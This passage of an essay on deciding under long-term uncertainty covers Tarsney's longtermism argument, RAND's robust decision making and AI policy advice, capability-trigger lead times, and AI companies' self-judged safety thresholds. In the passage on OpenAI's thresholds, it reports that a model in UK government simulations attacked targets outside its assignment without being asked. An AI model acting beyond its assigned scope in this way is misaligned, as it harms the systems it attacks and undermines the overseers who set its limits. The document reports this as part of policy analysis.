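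4. If people eventually spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of lives at stake grows roughly with the cube of time.

On these assumptions, preventing extinction has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.0135 per cent a year. The difference would then last 7,400 years or more on average. Nobody knows whether r is that low, and Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts made more than a century ahead that could help settle it.

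The argument can hold despite this ignorance because the payoff depends so heavily on r. With cubic growth, the expected value is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, so dividing r by ten multiplies the value by 10,000. If someone is 99 per cent sure that r is 0.1 per cent and gives a 1 per cent chance to 0.001 per cent, the unlikely case contributes about a million times as much to the total as the likely one. Far effects can therefore dominate the choice even for someone who thinks the effects of her own actions will almost certainly disappear.

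The argument mainly requires her to let tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what she does. Tarsney finds the case for longtermism robust for people who accept this. For those who don't, it may depend on plausible but not obvious claims, such as a low r or settlement in space. If ten billion people stayed on Earth, for example, the same tiny gain in probability would have to last some fifty million years to do as much good as the vitamins. The argument also fails under ordinary discounting, because a discount rate on wellbeing works just like r. Even 0.02 per cent a year would reverse the result.

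Tarsney accepts that people can sometimes make a predictable difference to the world a million years from now, for instance by burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground. Such differences usually don't matter, but nuclear waste is an exception.

### Choosing a plan without choosing a forecast

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND describe a method for making century-long decisions without first agreeing on a forecast. It later became known as robust decision making, and works roughly as follows:

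1. The people involved list their goals, the actions they could take and what they don't know.
2. Analysts use a computer model to work out how each plan would turn out in hundreds or thousands of different futures.
3. For each future, they calculate a plan's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.
4. They look for a plan whose regret is small in most futures, and then for the futures in which it still fails.
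5. They change the plan to deal with those failures and run the comparison again. Eventually they have a short list of plans and of the circumstances in which each would be a mistake.

Their worked example was economic growth and pollution in the 21st century, in a simple model with a rich and a poor region. The plans differed in how hard governments pushed to cut pollution per unit of output. Every plan fixed in advance did badly in some plausible futures. Mild policies failed when cleaner technology came slowly, and a crash effort wasted money when the technology would have come anyway. A plan that could adapt did better. It set a near-term environmental target but let governments relax it if the cost turned out too high.

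An invented example with two futures shows how such a plan can win. The costs are in billions:

| Plan | Clean technology comes quickly | Clean technology comes slowly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Crash programme | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Start modestly and review | 20 | 70 | 10 |

The modest plan is not the cheapest in any outcome, but it never costs over 10 billion more than the cheapest plan. It also has the lowest average cost whenever the probability of quick progress is between 25 and 75 per cent, so two forecasters who put that probability at 40 and 60 per cent should both choose it. A confident enough forecast still changes the decision, since someone who is 90 per cent sure of quick progress should do little.

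The analysts treated uninvented technology as an unknown rate, so they could vary how fast pollution per unit of output falls without saying which inventions would reduce it. A wide range of rates covers many surprises, but not an invention that causes a new kind of harm.

Somebody also has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Suppose the table had a third column in which clean technology never comes, and the plans cost 300, 80 and 200 billion. The modest plan's largest regret would rise to 120 billion, while the crash programme's would stay at 40 billion. Including a future can affect the result even if nobody has stated its probability.

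### How early a trigger has to be

Plans that adapt need a trigger, and the trigger has to allow for lead time. Suppose a government needs L months to respond to an AI capability that doubles every D months. The trigger must then sit at

2^(−L/D)

of the level that causes concern. If the response takes 24 months and the capability doubles every four, it will double six times in between, so the trigger belongs at 1/64 of the level of concern. If the capability doubles every seven months, the trigger belongs at about 1/11.

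Suppose the concern is AI that can do jobs that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours on METR's task-length scale. The trigger for spending money would be AI that can do 2.6-hour tasks on the faster trend, or 15.5-hour tasks on the slower one. It would be hard to persuade anybody to start spending when AI can do only an afternoon's work, because that doesn't look like an emergency.

A trigger therefore contains a forecast of speed, and the forecast can be wrong. This is how much warning each trigger gives:

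| Real doubling time | Trigger at 1/64 | Trigger at 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24 months | 14 months |
| 7 months | 42 months | 24 months |

A government that expects the slower trend and gets the faster one will be ten months late. In the opposite case, it will be ready 18 months early and may have spent money it needed elsewhere.

The lead time should also include delays in testing and deciding. If testers measure the capability only every six months, the government may need 30 months instead of 24, which moves the trigger on the faster trend from 1/64 to 1/181. Measurement errors also reduce warning time, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by about a year and a half of progress on the faster trend.

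Preparation can partly replace forecasting. If a government does the slow work in advance and cuts its response time to six months, it can set the trigger at about a third of the level of concern if the faster trend holds, or just over half if the slower one does. If it expects the wrong trend, it will then be less than three months late. The preparation itself has no trigger, so somebody must decide to fund it while the capability still looks distant.

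### RAND's advice on AI policy

Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, recommend planning for a range of AI futures instead of waiting for experts to agree on when general intelligence will arrive. They advise officials to separate policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. Government expertise, independent testing and forums for international coordination are worth having whether general intelligence arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements depend on an early arrival, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs depends on a late one. They want officials to state these assumptions so that it is clear which policies to reconsider when the evidence changes.

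They also match policies to the kind of evidence that should prompt action:

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security against dangerous capabilities | When tests show that a model has the capability, even if nobody can buy the model yet |
| Research, computing and training | Continuously, whatever the timeline |
| Help for workers | When job losses, wages or productivity figures show an effect |

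Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up. A government that waits for unemployment to rise before building them will therefore be too late, though it can use the rise as a trigger to start paying out.

Two suggested triggers for reassessing the longer timelines are AI that completes several-week software projects without help and AI that automates more than 50 per cent of AI research. The second could come very late, because research may already have sped up by the time half of it is automated. The capability would then be doubling faster than it was when officials chose the trigger.

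Both triggers lead only to a review. Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically, because people can't specify thresholds well in advance, disagree about what crossing one means, and can't foresee the circumstances. They note that AI has already saturated tests that were supposed to last for years and passed professional exams, without any dramatic change in policy. But this history can also support firmer commitments, because governments had not promised any particular response if an AI passed a bar exam, so their inaction is hardly surprising.

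This sorting also leaves the most difficult policies undecided. Sarma and colleagues weigh the case for preparing early, that being caught unprepared could be disastrous, against the concerns that regulation can hold back small companies and useful research and that fear of disaster can justify almost any expense. They favour measures that help in every scenario. But officials still need a probability and a date to decide on an expensive measure that helps only if powerful AI arrives soon.

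### Thresholds that companies set and judge themselves

The largest AI companies have written triggers into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels for each dangerous kind of capability. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

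OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in "OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra". On 1 September, OpenAI said in "Path to Astra" that the model had reached the Critical level.

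The declaration led to restrictions but did not stop the release. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools". Two days later it began giving selected organisations access to Astra, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

Much therefore depends on those safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, it attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, The Next Web reported in "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests".

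The first Critical model came only about seven months after the first High one. Anyone who needed two years to strengthen a power company's networks would have had to start before the High level was reached to finish before the first Critical model. OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, so it may have come early or late, but an error of a few months wouldn't change this.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also uses capability thresholds. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". The company still has to judge which thresholds its models have reached. In its June 2026 system card for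 Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

That judgement may be correct, but critics object to companies having so much discretion. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, complained in 2024 that Anthropic had given itself more by replacing precise thresholds with vaguer descriptions. A developer can also change a threshold, or the response it promised, as its models approach that threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies have such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to weaken their commitments.

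Companies have a reasonable defence because they see their models months before outsiders do and can change an obsolete test faster than a legislature can. OpenAI's decision on Astra also counts against the strongest version of the criticism, that no company would ever declare its own highest threshold crossed. But the complaint remains that the same company chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided which restrictions were enough.

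Sarma and colleagues want funders to support capability testing outside the leading companies, with secret test questions and access to models before release. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Outside evaluators could check whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the developer still decides what happens next unless the evaluators can also publish their findings or delay a release.
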